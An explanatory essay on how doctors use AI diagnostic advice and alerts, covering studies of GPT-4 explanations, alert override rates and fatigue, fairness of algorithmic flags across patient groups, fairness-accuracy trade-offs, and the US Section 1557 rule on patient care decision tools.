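An explanation could reduce discrimination loss if wrong advice came with visibly worse reasons. Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested this in *AI Transparency Paradox* with 257 medical students in China, who each assessed 15 real cases. The students gave their probabilities before and after seeing a diagnosis from GPT-4, which was right 73.4% of the time. Some also saw GPT-4's reasons.

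The reasons raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. When given reasons, students responded as if the AI were right 88% of the time when its advice was correct, and 79% of the time when it was incorrect. They trusted the correct advice slightly more, but they trusted both kinds too much. Both the gain and the loss in accuracy were about three times as large among students who had been unsure of the diagnosis.

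The researchers put the net benefit of explanations at 3.2 points. However, that is roughly what the gain from right advice contributes by itself (73.4% of 4.3). Subtracting the harm from wrong advice leaves

0.734 × 4.3 - 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9 points

So explanations still helped on average, even though they made the AI's errors more persuasive. If all errors are equally serious, these figures imply that explanations would help with any AI that is right more than 52% of the time. Khanna and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when the AI is confident enough. That would help if the AI's confidence was low in cases where it is right less than about half the time, or if the errors it persuades people to make are especially dangerous.

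The format of the explanation matters too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

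| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. Their data offer only limited support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with no explanation.

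Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned this way than when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this difference. But the reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format.

Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed a wrong first suggestion at least twice as often as the other groups. This result is more surprising, because doctors are used to comparing several possible diagnoses and the FDA's conditions favour a list of options over a single instruction. Only seven of the 20 cases had a wrong first suggestion, so the percentages could change a lot with different cases. Still, a hospital should not assume that a list makes its doctors more critical of the advice.

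### Why a doctor may rightly ignore an alert

In these experiments, doctors received advice about every case, and the conditions were fairly common. Hospital alerts often concern something rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are developing a dangerous infection, and an alert goes off for 80% of them and 10% of the other patients.

| | Infection | No infection | Share with infection |
|---|---|---|---|
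| Alert | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| No alert | 20 | 8,910 | 0.2% |

The alert multiplies the odds by eight, as the flag did for the original 1,000 patients, but only one alert in 13 (about 8%) is true. A doctor with no other evidence should ignore every such alert if it calls for a treatment with a threshold of 20%, but respond to every one if it calls only for a quick look at the patient, which might be worthwhile at 2%. A hospital that wants its doctors to take the alert seriously could therefore ask them to do less in response.

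A clinician's own knowledge may weaken the case for responding to an alert. Suppose she has already recognised the infection in 50 of the 80 patients with a true alert. Only 30 of the remaining 1,020 alerts are then true, or 2.9%, so the alert is even less reliable for the patients about whom it could give her new information.

Suppose a doctor examines every patient with an alert and always reaches the right conclusion. She treats 80 patients and dismisses the other 990 alerts, so the hospital records an override rate of 93%. A doctor who dismisses most alerts without reading them could have the same rate.

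Doctors' complaints sometimes concern what an alert adds to their own judgment. Sagona, Dai and colleagues, in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, mention a study of an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Emergency physicians feared that the system relied too heavily on blood samples. Some said they would be more likely to trust it if they heard about cases of sepsis that it had detected and they had initially missed, which are the cases that show the system's marginal value.

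### What a deployed alert shows

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies the introduction of software in a hospital system that flags scans with possible pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the lungs. The data cover more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists.

Radiologists agreed with 84% of the flags and with 97% of the scans that the software marked as clear. They rejected 30% of flags at first but only 12% by the second year. These flags differ from alerts on a ward because the radiologist has to read the scan anyway and can check the flag with little extra effort. This may be one reason the override rate is so much lower than in the infection example.

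The radiologists made their final readings after seeing the flag, so their agreement with it does not independently confirm that it was right. If their readings were always right, 84% would be the flag's predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really have an embolism.

The fall in rejections could mean that the software improved, that radiologists learned to trust a good tool, or that they stopped checking it properly. Suppose 84% of its flags were correct all along. When radiologists rejected 30 of every 100 flags, at least 14 of those rejected must have been correct. When they later rejected only 12 of every 100, they must have accepted at least four false ones. They would have gone from relying on the software too little to relying on it slightly too much, though they could well have made fewer errors overall.

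Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled over the period, while reading speed and patient mortality did not change. The stable mortality is reassuring about serious harm, but mortality is too coarse a measure to show whether a few patients in every hundred received treatment for a clot they didn't have. A hospital could find out by having experts who had not seen the flags re-read a random sample of the scans.

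Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Differences in patients, skill or treatment thresholds might justify part of that gap. If they do not justify all of it, some radiologists must be using the flags badly, but override rates alone do not show which ones.

### Telling distrust from fatigue

Some doctors ignore an alert because they have judged that it is usually false. Others have alert fatigue, which means they have stopped paying attention because there are so many alerts, however useful a particular one might be. A more accurate alert would persuade the first group to pay attention again, but doctors with alert fatigue might not notice it, so they first need fewer interruptions.

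A doctor who overrides true alerts as often as false ones may be dismissing them without reading them. Or she may be acting rationally because she has no evidence of her own and the alerts' predictive value is below her threshold for acting. Comparing the two override rates can't distinguish these explanations, and different things would change her behaviour in each case.

| Change | Rational distrust | Alert fatigue |
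|---|---|---|
| The hospital removes other, unrelated alerts | Same response to this alert | More responses |
| This alert becomes more accurate, and doctors know it | More responses | Little change |
| The doctor has already seen many alerts on this shift | Same response | Fewer responses |
| The alert now asks only for a quick check | More responses | Little change |

The comparison within a shift needs only the hospital's existing records, but it can mislead. Alerts are most frequent on busy shifts, when a rational doctor also has less time and should require a higher probability that an alert is correct before she interrupts other work. A gradual decline in her responses over several months is also ambiguous, since she may have learned that the alert is usually false.

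Removing unrelated alerts for a random half of the doctors would avoid both problems. If those doctors respond more often to an unchanged alert, its accuracy cannot be the reason. Records of how long they keep the alert open, and whether they then look at the patient's chart, would show whether they also read it more carefully.

To judge whether doctors' distrust is justified, the hospital also needs to know how well the alert detects the condition when doctors don't see it. It could run the software silently for a random group of patients, record which of them would have triggered an alert, and test those patients and a sample of the others for the condition. If doctors also noted which patients they were already worried about, the hospital could count how many correct alerts were for patients nobody had suspected.

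## Fairness when advice is trusted for some patients and not others

A hospital that breaks down its override rates by patient group may find that doctors act on an alert for one group and dismiss it for another. Prejudice is sometimes the cause, but a rational doctor can also do this when the algorithm has the same error rates for every group.

In the original example, 20% of patients need treatment, and the algorithm flags 80% of those who need it and 10% of those who do not. Suppose the hospital sees these patients, group A, and also group B, where the algorithm has the same error rates but only 8% of patients need treatment.

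| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 200 | 80 |
| Flagged and in need | 160 | 64 |
| Flagged but not in need | 80 | 92 |
| Share of flagged patients in need | 67% | 41% |
| Gain if the doctor follows the flag | 80 | -28 |

With a threshold of 50%, the doctor follows the flag in group A and ignores it in group B. As a result, 80% of the patients who need treatment in group A get it, and none of those in group B do. Before the hospital had the software, she treated nobody in either group, so an algorithm with equal error rates has created a gap in care.

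The doctor has not wronged the patients in group B. Those patients are no worse off than they were without the software, and following the flag would make them worse off on average. They have a stronger complaint against the hospital, which bought software whose flag is useful only for group A.

A stricter flag could help. The cautious algorithm from the beginning flagged 50% of the patients in need and 1% of the others. In group B it would flag 40 patients in need and about nine others, so a flagged patient would have an 81% chance of being in need. The doctor would follow the flag and gain 31 in group B, and her gain in group A would rise from 80 to 92. A stricter flag doesn't always help both groups. If correct treatment is worth 1.5, the threshold for treatment falls to 40%. Group A then does better with the original flag (160 against 142) and group B with the cautious one (51 against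 4), so a hospital that uses a single flag for everyone has to favour one group.

### A noisier signal for one group

Patchy records, as well as low need, can give a doctor reason to ignore a flag in one group. Suppose 20% of patients in group C need treatment, as in group A, but group C's records are patchier. This has the same effect as a faulty screen that reverses the flag at random for one patient in five. The flag then appears for 136 patients in need and 208 others, so a flagged patient has only a 40% chance of needing treatment, and the doctor is right to ignore the flag.

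An auditor who looked only at flags and overrides could not tell groups B and C apart. In both, about 40% of flagged patients need treatment and the doctor treats none of them. Better records would bring group C up to group A's gain of 80. Group B's records are already as good as group A's, but need is rarer there, so the flag's likelihood ratio has to exceed 11.5 for the doctor to follow it, compared with 4 in the other two groups. Comparing the algorithm's error rates would therefore reveal the problem in group C but not the one in group B.

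A hospital can also produce unequal reliance deliberately, like the cautious one described earlier that withdrew its AI from one age group after another.

### What the hospital could make equal

The hospital might try to make groups A and B equal in the algorithm's error rates, its calibration, the doctor's adherence to its advice or the benefit to patients. These goals lead to different results in this case.

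| What the hospital equalises | Doctor follows the flag in | Gain in A | Gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | A only | 80 | 0 |
| Calibration within each group | A only | 80 | 0 |
| Adherence, by requiring her to follow | A and B | 80 | -28 |
| Adherence, by removing the flag | neither | 0 | 0 |
| Benefit, with the original flag | neither | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, but with the cautious flag | A and B | 92 | 31 |

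If the software is calibrated within each group, it prints "67%" beside a flag in group A and "41%" beside a flag in group B. This protects group B from harm but gives it no benefit. If the groups are the same size and the software ignores the difference between them, it prints "57%" beside every flag, which is calibrated across all patients. A doctor who took that figure at face value would treat every flagged patient, and group B would lose 28.

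Equal adherence is a poor goal in itself, because the hospital can reach it by making doctors follow bad advice or by taking good advice away. With the cautious flag, doctors follow the advice equally in both groups because it is worth following in both.

Equal benefit is more attractive, but perfect knowledge would be worth 200 in group A and only 80 in group B, so the hospital could equalise the gains only by giving up some of the benefit it could provide to group A. It is fairer to compare the share of its possible gain that each group receives. With the original flag, group A gets 40% of its possible gain and group B gets nothing. With the cautious flag, group A gets 46% and group B gets 39%.

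The overall share of wrong decisions would be a misleading measure here. With the original flag, the doctor makes 120 wrong decisions per 1,000 patients in group A and 80 per 1,000 in group B. Group B would therefore appear better served, even though the doctor treats no one in it and all 80 errors leave a patient in need untreated.

### The case against formal parity

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue that popular fairness rules often hurt the people they are meant to protect. Their main example is screening for type 2 diabetes. Earlier research suggests that patients typically benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. The team used survey data on 18,000 Americans to build models that estimate this risk from age and body mass index, with or without race and ethnicity.

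Leaving out race and ethnicity makes the model underestimate diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimate it for White patients. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model without race and ethnicity predicts a risk of about 1.15% and advises against screening, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that predicted risk have diabetes. This model fails to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it, and recommends it for about 9% of White patients who could expect to be worse off for it.

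Equal screening rates cause similar damage. With a risk threshold of 1.5% for everyone, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. To screen the riskiest 85% of each group instead, they would need to lower the threshold to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some White patients would then have a test that isn't worth its cost, and some Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test.

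Equalizing error rates would also lead to wrong screening decisions in both groups. With the common threshold, screening misses 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Lowering the threshold to 0.9% for White patients and raising it to 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7%, but it would screen some White patients whose risk is too low to justify it and skip some Asian patients whose risk is high enough.

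This argument is convincing for diabetes screening, where the hospital can screen everyone who would benefit. But when resources are scarce, giving more to some people means giving less to others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city with a fixed budget for rides to court. In the simulation, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The plan that gets the most people to court produces 730 extra appearances and gives Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half of the rides produces 710 extra appearances. In a survey of 144 Americans about a similar choice, only 19% preferred the plan with the most appearances.

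Some people also object to basing a medical decision on a patient's race because they think it is wrong in itself, or fear that it encourages a belief in inborn differences between races. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that this view is reasonable, but they want its supporters to acknowledge the harm to patients' health from leaving race out.

The best reply is that developers can calibrate a score only against recorded outcomes, and those records can be unequal across groups. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on doctors' diagnoses instead of blood tests, it underestimated risk for every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, who may be less likely to have been diagnosed.

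The same fault could mislead the doctor about group B. Suppose the 8% base rate comes from diagnosis records that miss half of the patients in need, while the algorithm's error rates come from a trial that tested everyone. The true base rate is then 16%, and a flagged patient has a 60% chance of being in need, not 41%. The doctor should follow the flag, and her apparently rational distrust leads to 44 more wrong decisions per 1,000 patients in the group.

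Unequal error rates can also warn that an algorithm needs better data. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite speech-recognition systems that made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with White speakers. Nobody would expect one group's speech to be inherently harder to transcribe, so the gap pointed to a lack of training data. Group C is a medical example of the same problem. Parity is therefore more useful for finding where to collect better data than for deciding whom to treat.

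A legal draft, *Fairness Accuracy Tradeoff Myth* (2025), urges lawyers to stop treating fairness and accuracy as opposing goals and to ask who benefits and who loses from a design. In the diabetes example, the answer supports the critics of parity, because members of both groups lose under parity.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, work out which compromises between fairness and accuracy are worth considering. They describe each algorithm by its average error in each of two groups. One algorithm beats another if neither group's error nor the gap between the two errors is larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The algorithms that no other beats form the fairness-accuracy frontier.

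The shape of the frontier depends on whether the algorithm's inputs are group-skewed or group-balanced. Inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error whether the algorithm is tuned entirely for that group or entirely for the other. This can happen when the records describe one group more accurately than the other. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error when the algorithm is tuned entirely for it.

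According to the published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), making decisions less accurate for both groups to narrow the gap between them is justified only if the inputs are group-skewed. "Justified" here means that someone who cares enough about the gap would choose to do it. If the inputs are group-balanced, nobody would, however much they cared about fairness, because another algorithm would do better on all counts.

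A regulator often cannot choose the algorithm but can restrict its inputs by banning a variable, making it coarser or adding noise. Suppose a healthcare provider then picks whichever algorithm is most accurate overall. Liang and colleagues prove that the regulator can still achieve any point on the frontier that the provider considers at least as good as having no information. The regulator can do this with recommendations, as the designer does to persuade a doctor.

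One of their examples, translated into medicine, illustrates this power. Half the patients in each of two groups need treatment. A scan is always right in the first group but only 60% of the time in the second.

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 patients | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Scan banned | 500 | 500 |
| Scan allowed | 0 | 400 |
| Scan blurred for the first group only | 400 | 400 |

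A regulator that cares only about the gap, and must apply the same rule to both groups, will ban the scan. If it can set a different rule for each group, it will blur the first group's scans instead, which is better for everyone than a ban. But compared with allowing the scan, blurring leads to 400 wrong decisions in the first group and helps nobody in the second.

Liang and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should want this, but they cite an experiment in which 31% of participants chose more equal payments even though everyone received less. They consider a regulator who puts a fixed weight on each group's error and on the gap between the groups. They find that this regulator should reveal everything if a point of error in the better-served group matters more than a point of the gap, and should add noise to that group's information if it matters less. In medicine, adding noise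 means misdiagnosing people on purpose, and it is hard to see how a hospital could explain this to them.

### When withholding group identity helps or harms

Withholding group identity from the algorithm harms every regulator in this model, whatever its view of fairness, if the other inputs are strictly group-balanced. This means that each group has a strictly lower error when the algorithm is tuned for it. Liang and colleagues give the example of borrowers who often change address. Frequent moves may signal new jobs and good credit among people with high incomes, but evictions among people with low incomes. An algorithm that cannot distinguish the groups has to misjudge one of them. A symptom that means different things in men and women would create the same problem.

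When inputs are group-skewed, some regulators lose nothing by withholding group identity from the algorithm. For example, a regulator that considers only the worse-served group can tune the algorithm for that group without using group identity.

These results concern what the regulator can use when it designs the inputs. They do not imply that the provider should always receive the patient's race or sex. A regulator could use group identity to decide how much detail to pass on, but leave the identity itself out of the data the provider receives. Two otherwise identical patients from different groups might still be treated differently.

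Liang and colleagues also used data on 48,784 patients of a large academic hospital to predict, without using race, which patients would have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year. An algorithm tuned for Black patients was wrong about 4.2% of Black patients and 1.9% of White patients. One tuned for White patients was wrong about 4.9% of Black patients and 1.8% of White patients. The inputs are group-skewed because both algorithms were wrong more often about Black patients. With these data, the main way to narrow the gap in error rates is to make more mistakes about both groups. In a second set of data, on whether patients with diabetes would return to hospital, the error rate was about 39% for both men and women, and fairness and accuracy hardly conflicted.

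The first result looks different if we measure how much each group gains from the algorithm, because Black patients have the higher error rate but also benefit more. A rule that predicted nobody would be so ill would be wrong about 6% of Black patients and 2% of White patients. Compared with that rule, the algorithm tuned for Black patients removes a substantial part of their error and almost none of the error for White patients, who had little to gain.

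Estimates like these come from limited samples, so Liu and Molinari (2024) developed statistical tests for them in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. One is a test of whether leaving out an input is the best policy, and another is a test of whether a less discriminatory algorithm exists. In US employment law, someone who challenges a hiring process with unequal effects may have to show that such an alternative exists.

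### A blind algorithm and a biased doctor

The frontier describes algorithms whose output determines the decision. When a doctor decides, her own beliefs about each group also affect the outcome. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, prove that in that case, removing group information from a prediction can widen the disparity that the removal was meant to reduce.

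In the running example, suppose 20% of patients in each group need treatment, but the doctor wrongly believes that only 8% of group B do. The software ignores group membership. When it flags a patient in group B, she reasons that it doesn't account for how rarely such patients need treatment. She lowers her estimate of this patient's probability of needing treatment to 41% and doesn't treat them. She does treat the flagged patients in group A, so the blind algorithm has again created a gap in care.

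Now suppose the software calculates the probability separately for the patient's own group, and the figure is 67% in both groups. If the doctor knows how it was calculated, she has no reason to correct it herself, and she treats flagged patients in both groups. A blind score would show the same number, but she reads this one differently because it already accounts for the fact she was wrong about.

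Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess also ran an experiment in which online participants judged people's mathematics scores using predictions. Predictions that used gender reduced the average gap between participants' judgments of men and women. The participants were not clinicians, however, and doctors may hold firmer beliefs about their patients than the participants did about strangers' mathematics scores. Better information also cannot correct a doctor who understands the probabilities but requires more certainty before treating group B. If her threshold for that group is 70%, she will still ignore a flag that indicates a 67% probability.

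The biased doctor's override rates would look the same as those of a rational doctor whose patients in group B really need treatment less often. JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a briefing for Canadian policymakers, makes the general point that a disparity that widens after an organisation adopts an algorithm does not by itself show where the unfairness comes from. To find the source, the hospital would have to learn what share of the patients with ignored flags needed treatment. If about 41% did, the doctor was right, and if about 67% did, she was wrong. Reliable follow-up of about 50 such patients would usually be enough to tell.

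We cannot answer this question from the hospital data above, because they record models' errors and not the decisions of doctors who use the models. Doctors can overrule a model more often for patients of one race than another, so its error rates for each race are weak evidence about the care those patients receive. A better study would record doctors' decisions with and without the advice, separately for each group, and then establish which patients needed treatment.

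### Steering doctors for one group's benefit

A hospital that finds unequal reliance might change how the software presents its advice for one group. To get doctors to act on more flags in group B, it could print "treat" beside every flag and tell them only that 57% of flagged patients need treatment. A doctor who knew only this would follow the flag in both groups. In group B, 64 patients would get treatment they need and 92 would get treatment they don't need.

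The hospital could instead use the cautious flag for group B. This also gets doctors to follow the advice and makes it coarser, since many patients with moderately high scores are no longer flagged. But the group gains 31 instead of losing 28, and the doctor would still follow the flag if she knew exactly what it meant for these patients.

That suggests two conditions for fair steering. The doctor should still want to follow the advice once she knows what it means for that group, and the group's patients should be better off. The first condition is not enough on its own, because a doctor may want to follow a persuasive designer's advice even when her patients gain nothing from it. Different cut-offs for different groups can meet both conditions, but people who object to any use of group membership in medicine would still reject them.

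People sometimes want a favourable decision whether or not they qualify for it, as with a university place or a bed in a good rehabilitation clinic. Steering the decision-maker towards a favourable decision then helps them. *Access to Population-Level Signaling as a Source of Inequality* (Immorlica, Ligett and Ziani, 2018) compares two schools with equally able students. One reports its grades honestly, and the other chooses its recommendations to get as many students as possible into university. Like the doctor with her treatments, the university gains 1 from each qualified student it admits and loses 1 from each unqualified one. If the schools know exactly who is qualified, the strategic school gets twice as many students admitted as the honest one.

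Immorlica and colleagues show that an admissions test meant to reduce the inequality can increase it when both grades and the test are unreliable. In an example based on their model, 30% of students are qualified, grades are right 80% of the time and the test is right 70% of the time.

| Admitted per 1,000 students | Honest school | Strategic school |
|---|---|---|
| Without the test | 380 | 504 |
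| With the test | 210 | 420 |

Once the test is introduced, students at the honest school need a good grade and a pass on the test to be admitted. The strategic school recommends everybody, so its recommendation carries no information, and its students need only a pass, which is just enough to make them worth admitting. Patients could face a similar inequality if one hospital wrote frank referral letters to a rehabilitation clinic and another recommended all its patients warmly.

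When places are scarce, coarse information can also make decisions fairer. Suppose two patients compete for one place, and one would gain 10 from it and the other 9. If the clinic sees exact scores, the first patient always gets the place. If it sees only that both would benefit greatly, it can draw lots, which gives each patient an even chance and lowers the average benefit only from 10 to 9.5.

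Bai, Munagala and colleagues (2025) work out in *Fair Multi-agent Persuasion with Submodular Constraints* how much an intermediary can guarantee by this method. The decision-maker always chooses whatever seems to do the most good, and the intermediary decides how much detail to reveal and how to break ties. They prove that some policy comes within a factor of the best possible result on a family of fairness measures at once, from total benefit to the benefit of the worst-off person. This factor grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest possible benefit, and no policy can guarantee a factor that stays fixed however large the ratio is.

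The guarantee holds only if candidates' benefits are independent of one another, the limits on places have a particular mathematical form, and the decision-maker treats nearly equal candidates as equal. It also covers only measures that treat all candidates alike, which excludes those that give extra priority to a group that has been badly served in the past. Most importantly, it applies only to allocating scarce places. When a doctor can treat everyone who would benefit, she has no ties to break, so the result gives the hospital no reason to blur her information about any patient.

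### The US rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health law of 2010, prohibits discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals and other providers may not discriminate through such tools, as McDermott's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains. The definition includes paper flowcharts for triage as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

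In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the part of the rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to cover gender identity. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that the department will not enforce that part. The department's formal notice, HHS (2026), appeared on 2 June 2026. The ruling left the duties on decision tools otherwise intact, so at that date they still covered discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, age or disability, and other forms of sex discrimination.

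The rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use a protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. It doesn't specify which measure of fairness to equalise. Because the rule covers how a tool is used as well as how it is designed, a hospital should also check which patients' flags its doctors ignore. The duty to identify tools covers both diabetes models, since both use age. But only the more accurate model also uses race and ethnicity, so a hospital worried about accusations of racial discrimination might switch to the one that uses neither, which serves Asian patients worse.
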